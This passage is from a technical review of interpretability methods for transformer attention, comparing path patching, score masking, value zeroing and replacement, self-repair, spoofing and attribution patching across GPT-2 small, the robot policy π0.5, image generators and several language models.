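Reversing the position clue alone lowered the logit difference by 4.54, compared with 1.78 for the name clue. With both reversed, the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The two effects are nearly additive, since $2.31P + 0.99N$ approximates the values in the table with an average error of 7% of the baseline. Here $P$ and $N$ equal 1 for an original clue and −1 for a reversed one, and $N = 0$ for a random name. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the main message as an instruction not to attend to the name in a particular position, either the first or the second.

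These numbers are for the group as a whole, so they don't show how much head 8.6 contributes by itself. They also come from replacing whole outputs, so the change can reach the answer by any route. The shift in the Name Movers' attention links the result to their queries.

The position clue comes from earlier heads that detect the repetition at the second "John". Altering the position clue in those heads' outputs had at least 88% of the effect of altering the S-Inhibition heads directly. Changing the names but keeping the positions had less than 8% of that effect.

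Wang and colleagues also used their account to write prompts that should confuse the model. If GPT-2 small relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should interfere. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases where the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. This is useful support because it doesn't involve an internal edit, although the researchers admit that someone could have found such prompts without studying the circuit.

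The full 26-head circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference when the researchers replaced every other head's output with its average. But the account is incomplete. A search for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. Ablating all three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated (self-repair).

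### Changing one route or all of them

Path patching is a local edit because it changes only what one downstream component receives. Replacing a head's output in the residual stream is a global edit because every later component can read the change. The two edits can have opposite effects. Suppose two later heads read the same signal, which causes one to raise the logit difference by 3 and the other to lower it by 1. Removing the signal for both heads lowers the logit difference by 2, but removing it only for the second head raises it by 1.

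Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found a case like this in GPT-2 small. They edited only the part of an upstream head's output that a downstream head uses to compute its attention score. To find that part, they split the score into 64 terms with a singular value decomposition. Leaving out biases and the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$,

$$x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(u_k^{\top} x_i)(w_k^{\top} x_j)$$

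where $u_k$ and $w_k$ are directions in the residual stream and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pair. They kept the largest positive terms and discarded the rest, which together added nothing to the score. Usually 20 terms or fewer remained, and often only 2 or 3. Head 8.6 consistently used about six.

A global ablation removed the upstream head's contribution along these directions from its output, and a local ablation removed it only from the downstream head's input. The edits were small. After a local ablation, the cosine similarity between the edited and original vectors was generally above 0.999.

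For most downstream heads, both kinds of ablation lowered the logit difference. Head 9.6, one of the Name Movers, was an exception. Globally removing the signals into its query made the model worse, but locally removing them made it better. The head's attention score fell in both cases, and in the local edits the improvement was proportional to that fall. The global result is poor evidence about head 9.6, because most of the harm must have come from other components that lost the same signals.

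This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that head 9.6 directly supports the correct name, but the tests differ. Wang and colleagues measured the head's direct effect on the logits, which excludes any response from later heads. Franco and Crovella weakened its attention slightly and let the change affect every later layer. Two later heads, 10.7 and 11.10, normally lower the correct name's logit, and Wang and colleagues found that they lowered it less after the Name Movers were ablated. A similar response could turn a small loss from head 9.6 into a net gain, but this is a guess. Franco and Crovella conclude only that head 9.6 may have a different role from the other Name Movers.

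### Patching where a head looks and what it carries

Recent studies have separated the parts of a head's output more directly, by copying queries, keys, values or attention patterns from one run into another. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* is perhaps the clearest example. Each image was a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and the model had to name the letter inside a given shape. For example, the question might be about a star in the run under study and about a heart in the donor run (the one copied from), which has a different image. The researchers chose the letters so that each kind of copied information would lead to a different answer.

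They first replaced the whole outputs of 16 "binding heads" at the word that names the shape. They then copied individual parts, using the eight heads with the strongest effect for queries and the eight with the strongest effect for keys. Most of these were also binding heads. The percentages come from 500 pairs of runs that they had not used to select the heads.

| Copied from the donor run | Answer afterwards, always read from the original image | Share of cases |
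|---|---|---|
| Whole head outputs | Letter at the place where the donor image has its heart | 85.9% |
| Queries | Letter inside the heart | 81.0% |
| Keys of the image tokens | Letter at the place where the donor image has its star | 83.1% |
| Queries and keys | Letter at the place where the donor image has its heart | 95.0% |
| Values of the image tokens | Unchanged | 95.4% |

The queries encode the request, and the keys encode the layout of the image. The model chooses a panel by matching the queries to the keys. Editing the head's whole output transfers that choice but can't show how the model made it.

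According to the paper, the values these heads read contain only a panel's location, and the panels sit in the same places in both images. The donor's values were therefore nearly equivalent to the originals for this purpose, so the last row doesn't show that the values are irrelevant.

The values made the difference in another group of 16 heads, the "relay heads", which act at the colon just before the answer. When these heads kept their own queries and keys but read the donor's values, the answer moved to the donor's panel in 87.5% of cases. To test the connection between the two groups, the researchers edited the binding heads in one run and passed only the resulting values through the relay heads into an unedited run. The answer moved in 89.0% of cases. When they kept the edit to the binding heads but gave the relay heads their original values, the original answer returned in 99.8% of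 cases. Practically all of the binding heads' effect on the answer therefore passed through the relay heads' values.

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* applies a similar separation to models that run the same layers repeatedly. The researchers trained a linear map that edits a model's internal state between loops so that the model takes the desired next step in a task. When the language model Ouro-2.6B had to track a letter through eight transfers between people, this steering raised its correct answers from 0 to 251 out of 256. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 heads from the steered run into the unsteered one gave 248 correct answers, while copying only their values gave none, so the steering worked through these heads almost entirely by changing their attention patterns.

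The separation was less clean in a small model trained to follow paths through graphs. Steering raised its accuracy from 39.2% to 99.7%. Copying the steered attention patterns into the unsteered run raised accuracy to 61.6%, which is 37% of that gain. Copying the unsteered patterns into the steered run lowered accuracy to 68.1%, which removed 52% of the gain. The two shares would be equal if the effects of the patterns and of everything else added up. They may differ because patterns and values interact, or because equal changes inside a model can change accuracy by unequal amounts.

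Jiang and colleagues found the opposite in their experiment with conflicting retrieved texts, where replacing the values recovered most of the effect and replacing the weights recovered little. The choice of runs probably explains much of this difference. Their two runs contained different texts, so the values carried different content. In the steering experiment, both runs used the same text and differed mainly in which part of it the model needed next.

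## Do the methods agree when applied to the same tokens?

Attention sinks are a good test case for comparing interventions because the formulas predict that masking a sink will disturb a head strongly, while zeroing the sink's value will change little. Several studies from 2026 applied different edits to the same tokens or heads, and their results fit this prediction better inside the attention layer than at the final output.

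### The BOS token of a robot policy

Zheng and colleagues ran the fullest comparison, on the robot-control model π0.5. Its action tokens can attend to the images, the instruction and a BOS token at the start of the input. BOS looks like a typical sink. In 12 of the 18 layers, the action tokens give it more attention than they give the images or the instruction. In layer 1, BOS gets 78% of their attention, the images 1% and the instruction 11%. The BOS value vector in that layer has a length of 0.73, compared with medians of 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for language tokens.

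The researchers tested π0.5 in RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, with 50 attempts at each of five tasks, such as closing a fridge or moving an object from a counter to a cabinet. They also measured how much each edit changed the planned actions in 15 starting situations. π0.5 begins each plan with random noise and refines it in ten steps, so they used the same observation and noise for the edited and unedited plans and computed the root-mean-square difference between them.

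| Edit to BOS | Median change in planned actions | Successes in 250 attempts | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 | – |
| Score masking | 0.036 | 116 | +3.6 (−1.5 to +8.7) |
| Value zeroing | 0.238 | 140 | +13.2 (+7.0 to +19.4) |
| Value replacement | 0.003 | 107 | 0.0 (−4.6 to +4.6) |

For comparison, changing only the starting noise moved the plan by about 0.33 in a separate sample. Zeroing the BOS value moved it about 70% as far, while replacing the BOS value with one from another situation had almost no effect. Replacing only the value's direction, or only its length, also changed the plan by 0.003 or less.

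Zheng and colleagues conclude that the BOS value acts roughly as a shared bias, a constant that the heads add whatever the robot sees. The model's actions depend on having this constant, but hardly on which observation it came from. The replacement result would be weak evidence by itself, because if the BOS value is nearly the same in every situation, swapping in the donor's value changes little. The large effect of zeroing rules out the alternative explanation that the model ignores the BOS value.

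The actions depended on the constant, but the robot did better without it. Successes rose most for closing the fridge, from 19 to 33 out of 50, and did not rise for moving the object. In a second run of the five tasks, zeroing the value raised successes from 114 to 129, and halving it raised them to 128. On five reversed tasks, such as opening the fridge, zeroing raised them from 99 to 118. The robot also tended to finish sooner. In the second run, attempts that succeeded both with and without the edit averaged 393 steps with it and 443 without.

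Faster movement could explain part of the gain in success, since every attempt has a time limit, but the researchers don't establish the mechanism. Action size tracked the scaling of the BOS value on the main checkpoint (a saved version of a model's trained parameters) but not on a second one. The researchers observed the gain in success on only one checkpoint and don't claim it as a general property of BOS tokens.

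Masking moved the actions much less than zeroing, although both remove BOS's contribution. Masking also boosts the other tokens, which might replace what BOS had supplied. Zheng and colleagues tested this explanation by computing the immediate change each edit would cause in unedited runs, measured after the output projection and the gate that scales each layer's attention output. The change had an average length of 5.67 for masking and 2.96 for zeroing. Masking therefore caused the larger local disturbance, as the formulas predict for a sink, but it moved the final actions less than a sixth as far as zeroing did.

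Including the queries left out of these averages, which gave BOS nearly all their attention, would probably have widened the local gap.

The study doesn't establish why masking causes the larger local change but has the smaller final effect. One possibility is that zeroing removes nearly the same vector at every position and refinement step, so its effects accumulate, while the changes from masking vary with the input and partly cancel. Later layers may also be less sensitive to an amplified version of content they normally receive than to the loss of a constant vector. The 5.67 is also an average over layers, so a few layers where masking causes large but harmless changes could dominate it.

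### The first and last action tokens

Earlier researchers called the first and last of π0.5's 50 action tokens "radial action sinks" because they attract extra attention. The excess is modest, with the two tokens together receiving an average of 5.4% of the attention that goes to action tokens, compared with 4% if all action tokens received equal shares.

Zheng and colleagues traced the excess to the position encoding by changing only the rotation of the queries and keys. In the first layer, at the start of refinement, the endpoints received 7.2% of the attention among action tokens with the rotation and exactly 4.0% without it. When the researchers gave the two outermost positions to tokens in the middle of the plan, those tokens received 7.0%. Deeper in the network, removing the rotation in one layer often did not eliminate the excess. In layer 12, halfway through refinement, it left the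 endpoints' share at about 15%, but also removing the action tokens' rotation in all earlier layers reduced the share to 4.0%.

Unlike a sink, which has small values, the endpoints have value vectors 2% to 3% longer than the average for action tokens, and their contributions to the layer's output are about 50% larger. The researchers edited both endpoints in every layer and, as a control, replaced the values of two tokens near the start of the plan. The last column shows how far the edit moved the five actions that the robot carries out before planning again.

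| Edit | Change in success, in percentage points | Movement of the executed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints, score masking | +3.2 | 0.011 |
| Endpoints, value zeroing | +2.8 | 0.021 |
| Endpoints, value replacement (three donors) | −3.6, −7.2, −3.2 | 0.003, 0.016, 0.017 |
| Third and fourth tokens, value replacement | −28.4 | 0.006 |
| Third and fifth tokens, value replacement | −25.2 | 0.006 |

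The unedited model succeeded in 113 of 250 attempts. Masking and zeroing the endpoints gave almost the same result, with 121 and 120 successes. This makes sense because the endpoints hold so little attention that masking them raises the other weights only slightly. BOS holds 78% of the attention in one layer, so masking it raises the other weights far more, and the two edits gave different results.

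Replacement was slightly worse than either removal. The estimates for all three donors were negative, but only one was significant at the usual threshold, and only without correcting for the seven edits tested. This is consistent with a model that can do without a value but performs slightly worse when given wrong content. The totals also don't show how results differed between tasks. With the first donor, success fell by 18 points when the robot had to open a cabinet and rose by 14 when it had to open a drawer.

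How far an edit moved the executed actions was a poor guide to how much it reduced success. Replacing the values of the control tokens, near the start of the plan, moved the executed actions less than zeroing the endpoints did, but it reduced successes by more than half. This may be partly because the robot carries out the third, fourth and fifth actions but never the fiftieth, so the control tokens differ from the endpoints in more than position. Replacing two middle tokens whose actions the robot never carries out would separate the effect of position from the effect of being carried out, but the researchers haven't done this. They also didn't mask or zero the control tokens, so we can't compare the methods on those tokens.

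### Sinks in image generators

Two studies tested sinks in models that generate images from text. Most of these models use diffusion, which starts with noise and refines the whole image over many steps. Wu and Summa worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), in which text and image tokens attend to each other. At each refinement step, they defined each head's sink as the token receiving the most attention, and masked its scores while the model processed 553 prompts.

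The results were measured with three kinds of score. CLIP-T compares the image with its prompt, using a separate model that represents both. HPS-v2 and ImageReward predict how much people would like the image. LPIPS measures how different the edited image looks from the unedited one with the same random seed.

| Layers edited | Sinks masked per head | Change in CLIP-T | Change in HPS-v2 | LPIPS |
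|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | −0.0005 | +0.0003 | 0.19 |
| 6, 12 and 18 | 1 | +0.0009 | +0.0001 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 5 | +0.0011 | −0.0020 | 0.31 |

All the changes in CLIP-T were within 0.002, the limit Wu and Summa had set for a negligible difference. The images still changed visibly, particularly when sinks were masked. In a 64-prompt test that masked the same token in every head of layer 12, masking the top sink gave an LPIPS of 0.347, compared with 0.053 for a random token. Layout, viewpoint and style often changed while the image still showed what the prompt asked for.

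When more tokens were masked, HPS-v2 fell further for sinks than for random tokens. The difference was 0.005 with 10 tokens masked and 0.020 with 50. CLIP-T showed no clear change in either case. Depending on the measure, one could therefore conclude from the same edit that sinks are unnecessary, that they shape the whole image, or that they make it slightly more appealing.

Wu and Summa also replaced the sinks' value vectors with zeros, with the average value, or with a mixture of the average and the original. They report a flat curve and conclude that edits to scores and values agree. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the main result because the sweeps used only 32 prompts. Even for complete score masking, the confidence interval for CLIP-T ran from −0.0034 to +0.0025, wider than the limit for a negligible change. Their check that the edit had worked also measured attention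 to the first token in the sequence, which is the actual sink in SD3 less than 0.2% of the time, so the sweeps may have edited a less important token.

*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares three edits on the 50 heads in each model that concentrated their attention most strongly on one token, called a sink. The edits lower the sinks' scores by 10, zero the sinks' values, or remove the heads' outputs. Lowering a score by 10 divides the odds of a token's weight by about 22,000, which nearly masks the token. Two of the models, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, use diffusion. The third, Infinity-2B, is autoregressive and builds an image from coarse to fine scales, with each scale attending to the earlier ones.

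The table gives the average percentage change across four scores: HPS-v2, ImageReward, GenEval and DPG-Bench. The last two are benchmarks that check whether the image matches the prompt.

| Edit | FLUX.1 | Z-Image | Infinity-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the sinks' scores | −0.19% | −0.36% | −2.79% |
| Zeroing the sinks' values | −0.71% | −0.58% | −5.45% |
| Removing the heads' outputs | −4.19% | −2.36% | −6.56% |

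As with BOS in the robot policy, zeroing the values changed the output more than suppressing the scores did. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the sinks' values carry useful information. The robot results suggest that the values may instead be a constant that later layers depend on. Zeroing them would then do damage even though they contain nothing about the particular image, while lowering the scores would do less because attention would shift to other tokens, whose values would replace the sink's. Replacing a sink's value with one from another prompt could distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

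Head removal did the most damage in all three models, but it also removes the heads' output from all other tokens. To test whether the damage was specific to sink heads, the researchers removed other sets of 50 heads from Z-Image. The average score fell by 2.36% for the sink heads, 1.84% for random heads, and 1.60% for the heads with the least concentrated attention. Most of the loss from removing sink heads would therefore have occurred with any 50 heads.

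The results for Infinity-2B differ most from those of Wu and Summa. Its sink is the first token, which is the only token at the coarsest scale and so represents the whole image. Removing it from the first scale onwards reduced the GenEval score from 64.56 to 11.37. Removing it from the third scale onwards gave 53.82, and from the fourth 62.90, presumably because the finer tokens already contained the necessary information from it by then. A sink of this kind has content that the model needs early, so these results can't be assumed to hold for a BOS token with a small, constant value.

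The studies of diffusion models mostly agree that suppressing attention to sinks has little effect on overall scores, but they differ on whether it affects how well images follow the finer details of the prompt. Wu and Summa used the prompts from GenEval but not its scoring, which checks details such as the number, colour and position of objects. Li and colleagues did use the scoring. When they removed three frequent sinks from FLUX.1 throughout generation, GenEval fell from 67.14 to 64.81, while DPG-Bench and ImageReward rose slightly. CLIP-T might miss such a loss. However, Wu and Summa found no change when a separate model answered questions about their images, so the drop may be specific to FLUX.1 or to the choice of tokens.

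### Restoring an output or blocking a read

Kukreja and colleagues compared edits to the same attention heads in language models given questions preceded by irrelevant text. Adding "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. The researchers tested five models on factual questions with prefixes of about 12 or about 100 tokens.

In one edit, they kept the prefix in the prompt but replaced the last-position outputs of the heads in the middle third of the layers with those from a run on the question alone. The table shows how much the prefix had lowered the correct answer's logit and what share of that drop the edit reversed.

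| Model | Loss, short prefix | Recovered | Loss, long prefix | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.45 | 61% | 1.88 | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 57% | 1.57 | 60% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.53 | 90% | 1.23 | 71% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.38 | 41% | 1.72 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (a gain of 0.52) | – | 0.48 | −6% |

The paper summarises these results as a recovery of 41% to 90%. That range leaves out Qwen with the long prefix, where the edit had no clear benefit.

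In the other edit, the researchers masked the same heads' attention from the last position to the prefix. This raised the correct answer's logit by at most 0.17. Restoring the outputs had raised it by roughly 0.4 to 1.0 in seven of the eight cases with a recovery. In the eighth, GPT-2 XL with the short prefix, restoring them raised it by only about 0.15, so the two edits may have worked equally well there.

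The gap arises because a head's output can change even if the head doesn't attend to the prefix. The question tokens come after the prefix and can attend to it in earlier layers, so a head that attends only to the question may still receive altered vectors. The query at the last position may also have changed. Masking does not remove these indirect effects, while restoring the output removes all of them at that head.

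Restoration also has an unfair advantage, because outputs from an undistracted run may already support the right answer. The experiment shows that the disturbance passes through the outputs that restoration replaces, but replacing them also discards useful information from the prompt. When the prefix stated the answer, the same edit removed 45% to 87% of the benefit in four models and 33% in Qwen.

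### Was it the removal or the boost?

Kukreja and colleagues then looked for heads that read the prefix while contributing less to the correct answer. They call these intrusion heads. They chose 20 for each model, leaving out heads that retrieve answers from helpful text. They split each head's output into a part $P$ read from the prefix and a part $U$ read from everything else.

The prefix part increased support for words from the irrelevant text, such as "Computers", but hardly affected support for the correct answer. In GPT-2 XL with the short prefix, the 20 heads' direct contribution to the correct answer's logit fell by 2.95, and only 0.04 of this came from $P$. The rest came from weaker contributions by the question. The drop was much smaller in Llama (0.06) and Mistral (0.07).

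Masking the prefix removes $P$ and, by the masking formula, also boosts $U$. To find out which change helps, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with four versions. Here $a$ is the weight that the head gives to the prefix:

$$\text{removal: } U \qquad \text{boost: } P + \frac{U}{1-a} \qquad \text{both: } \frac{U}{1-a} \qquad \text{boosting everything: } \frac{P+U}{1-a}$$

The third version makes the change that masking would make to a head's output if the head's inputs stayed the same. The fourth tests whether a larger output would help regardless of its content. The table gives the change in the correct answer's log probability with the long prefix.

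| Model | Removal | Boost | Both | Boosting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.018 | −0.002 | −0.022 | −0.033 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.016 | +0.029 | +0.017 | +0.038 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.064 | +0.035 | −0.016 | −0.831 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.051 | +0.013 | +0.064 | −5.107 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.156 | +0.139 | +0.277 | −0.281 |

The benefit of masking had a different source in each model where it helped. In Pythia, it came mostly from removing the prefix part. In GPT-2 XL, removal and boost helped about equally. In Mistral, removal alone did slight harm, and the whole benefit came from the boost. Mistral's heads had attended too little to the question, but a researcher who saw only that masking helped might conclude that they had attended to something harmful.

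Masking lowered the strongest logit among the prefix words in all five models, so it reduced the distraction even where it didn't help the correct answer. Most effects on the correct answer were small. The largest, +0.277 in GPT-2 XL, multiplies the answer's probability by about 1.3, while Mistral's gain multiplies it by less than 1.02.

The mask did better in a practical test on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers used the factual questions to select about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1% of all heads. They then masked these heads' attention to the context in four other tasks that included irrelevant material. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each edit recovered.

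| Task | Mask on about 10 heads | Mask on 20 heads, including retrieval heads | Replacing the whole residual vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics with irrelevant quantities (GSM-DC) | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| School mathematics with an irrelevant sentence (GSM-IC) | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| Questions over several passages (HotpotQA) | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| Medical questions (PubMedQA) | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
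| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

Masking twice as many heads recovered about half as much accuracy. The larger set included heads that also retrieve helpful information, so masking it blocked some of that information too. The last column comes from replacing the residual stream at the last position, in one late layer, with the one from a run without the distracting text. This indicates how much accuracy an intervention at that point could recover, but it isn't a practical remedy because it requires the clean prompt at every step of the answer.

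Masking ten heads helped a lot, although masking a third of all layers had done little. The location of the heads explains part of this difference. In four of the five models, at least 14 of the 20 heads with the highest intrusion scores were in the last third of the layers, outside the middle block. The measures also differ. A small change in a logit can restore accuracy if two answers are nearly tied, and in a worked solution the mask acts again at every token the model writes. The results for Llama are still hard to reconcile. The mask on 20 heads made Llama's factual answers slightly less likely after a long prefix, but the ten-head mask recovered 70.6% of its lost accuracy on GSM-IC.

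The ten-head mask needs no clean run, but someone has to specify which tokens are context, and the mask blocks those heads' attention to relevant and irrelevant context alike. When the researchers put an irrelevant prefix and a helpful one in the same prompt and masked attention from 20 intrusion heads to both, the correct answer became less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

### Deleting the least-attended tokens

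Whether researchers rescale the remaining weights also matters when they delete tokens that receive little attention. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, wanted to measure how many tokens a language model uses. For every query in every head and layer, they kept the $N$ tokens with the highest attention weights and set the other weights to zero. In nine models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, they looked for the smallest $N$ that kept the model's average prediction loss within a chosen margin, such as 5%, of the original.

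The main experiments used weight zeroing. Repeating the test with renormalisation could substantially reduce the number of tokens a model needed. Part of the apparent need for many tokens therefore came from zeroing itself, which shrinks each head's output by discarding some of its total attention weight.

An extreme case shows how this can happen. Suppose a head spreads its attention equally over 1,000 tokens with identical values. With weight zeroing, keeping $N$ of them leaves $N/1{,}000$ of the output, so the head needs 950 tokens to stay within 5% of the original. With renormalisation, a single token reproduces the output exactly. If the context grows to 2,000 such tokens, the count under weight zeroing rises to 1,900, although the extra tokens add no new information, while the count under renormalisation stays at 1.

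This complicates another of the study's findings, that models needed more tokens in longer contexts, though a smaller fraction of the total. Mudarisov and colleagues lengthened the context from 256 to 2,048 tokens while scoring predictions for the same 128 final tokens. The added text improved the predictions, so the models were probably using some of it. But the required number could rise even without new useful information, because the weights were spread over more tokens. When the researchers kept one relevant fact fixed and added up to 4,000 tokens of background, several models needed many more tokens to preserve their answers. The extra text had pushed the fact down the attention ranking and reduced its share of the weight.

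Ranking tokens by weight times value length, instead of weight alone, clearly reduced the number of tokens required only in Llama-2-7B. The two rankings gave similar results in most of the other models. Choosing tokens at random did far worse than either ranking, so attention weights are useful for identifying which tokens a head can lose, even though they are a poor guide to what a sink does.

Renormalisation enlarges the surviving weights, which helps in this setting but can cause problems when the dropped token is an attention sink. If the dropped tokens together hold 5% of a head's attention, the remaining weights grow by only about 5%, which restores the normal size of the output. If the dropped token holds 78%, as BOS does on average in layer 1 of π0.5, the remaining weights grow to about 4.5 times their original size.

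## What makes a result misleading, and which checks help?

Ablating a component may barely change the output even if the model normally relies on it, because later components can compensate (self-repair). This happened with the Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small. An edit can also cause damage that has little to do with the information it removed. A quick estimate of an edit's effect can be wrong by orders of magnitude.

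### Effects that later layers hide

Researchers detect self-repair by comparing a component's direct and total effects. The direct effect is the amount the component's output adds to the answer's logit, with everything after it held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the component and let later layers respond. The total effect should usually be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation also removes an input to later layers.

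In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a Chinchilla language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output at the last position with that layer's output on other prompts, using 15 replacements per prompt because the results of single replacements varied a lot. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect.

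When an attention layer was ablated, later layers compensated in two ways. A later attention layer often increased its support for the answer, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The paper's 92% figure for layer 23 describes how closely the compensation tracked the removed effect across prompts, not how much of the effect it restored.

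Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so self-repair must have at least one other cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

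If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair when ablated, across several model families. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda warn that dividing self-repair by the direct effect often gives extreme, meaningless values, so no single percentage describes how much models compensate for a missing head.

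Some of the compensation requires no response from any later head or MLP. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the divisor falls to some $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

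Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in the divisor has offset more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough.

Compensation can also come from a later component that normally opposes the ablated one. If a head adds 1 to a logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons often accounted for much of this compensation, though the neurons differed between prompts. McDougall and colleagues (2023) had described similar behaviour in attention heads they called copy suppression heads, which lower a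 token's logit when the token appears in the context and earlier components already predict it. Ablating those earlier components weakens the suppression.

Such opposition seems to be common even when nobody edits the model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream across about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, the contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, which means that the later of two equally long contributions cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average. They report that a layer's correction grows roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution, so ablating a layer should also weaken the correction that follows it. This would look like self-repair even though the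 model has no backup for the missing layer. It can't fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 lacks the pattern and still compensates when its Name Movers are ablated.

Reporting a head's direct effect next to its total effect helps to reveal compensation. If the direct effect is large but the total effect is small, later components probably compensate for the head. The comparison doesn't help with a head like 8.6, which has little direct effect because it works by changing where other heads attend. In that case, researchers can use path patching or freeze later components to stop them from compensating, or ablate the suspected backups together with the head.

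Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is less of a problem for finding the main components behind a behaviour. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after losing part of their measured effect. Components near the cutoff are easier to misclassify.

### Damage caused by the replacement

An ablated head still sends some vector to later layers, and that vector can itself cause damage. Li and Janson call this effect spoofing. The replacement vector can either make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or conflict with information from the rest of the network and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

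To limit spoofing, Li and Janson look for the constant $a^*$ that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original ones, on average over the task:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(x \mid \text{do}(c = a)),\, f(x)\big)$$

Gradient descent, starting from the component's average output, approximates $a^*$, the constant replacement that does the least damage on average. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than $a^*$. Zero and the average output are constants themselves. Taking the output from a random other input amounts to drawing a constant at random, so its expected damage is an average over constants and can't be below the minimum. If one of these replacements does more damage than $a^*$, the excess can't come from losing information about the prompt, because $a^*$ contains none either.

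The table compares the replacements on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The middle column inverts the ratios that Li and Janson report for the median component. The last column shows how well each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from a matched sentence with different names.

| Replacement for the component's output | Damage relative to the best constant | Rank correlation with the matched sentence |
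|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.590 |
| Output on a random other input | 5.6 | 0.828 |
| Average over sentences with changed names | 3.2 | 0.833 |
| Average over the task | 3.0 | 0.825 |
| Output on the matched sentence | 1.1 | 1 |
| Best constant | 1 | 0.907 |

Zeroing overstated the damage most and also ranked the components differently. Random outputs did almost twice as much damage as averages but ranked the components equally well. The component does produce these random outputs on other inputs, so the problem must come from combining them with the rest of the run. For example, a head's output from another sentence may point to a name that isn't in the current one.

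Zeroing a head's output can make a helpful head look harmful. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only the final normalisation could change in response. Zeroing the head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, although the head had been supporting that token. For another head in the same layer, on the tokens it supported most, zeroing the output reduced the normalisation divisor every time. Replacing the output with its average did so 98.75% of the time, and replacing it with output from other text did so 90.66% of the time. They recommend either not using zeros or freezing the normalisation during the ablation.

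The best constant can hide the importance of a head that writes the same useful vector on every prompt. A matched sentence keeps most of the context intact, but many behaviours have no obvious matched prompt. Using two replacements is often more informative than looking for a single correct one, as in the robot policy, where zeroing the BOS value and replacing it had different effects.

### Estimates that miss large effects

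Exact patching requires a separate run for every component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations that a researcher could patch, so testing them all is impractical. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates the effects from gradients. For a component with value $n$ on the clean prompt and $\tilde{n}$ on another prompt, the estimated change in the output measure $L$ is

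$$\hat{I} = (\tilde{n} - n)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues found in *AtP\** (2024) that the method misses important queries and keys, mostly because the gradient is almost zero where the softmax is saturated.

The earlier example of a saturated head shows how large the error can be. Its scores are 10, 1 and 0, and its values are 0, 2 and −1. Suppose the key from the other prompt lowers the first score from 10 to 0. The gradient of the head output with respect to this score is about −0.0002, so the estimated change is 0.002. In fact, the weights become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, and the output rises by 0.94, which is more than 450 times the estimate.

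The improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax with the new query or key and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. For a changed query, the estimate becomes

$$\hat{I}_Q = \sum_j (a_j' - a_j)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}$$

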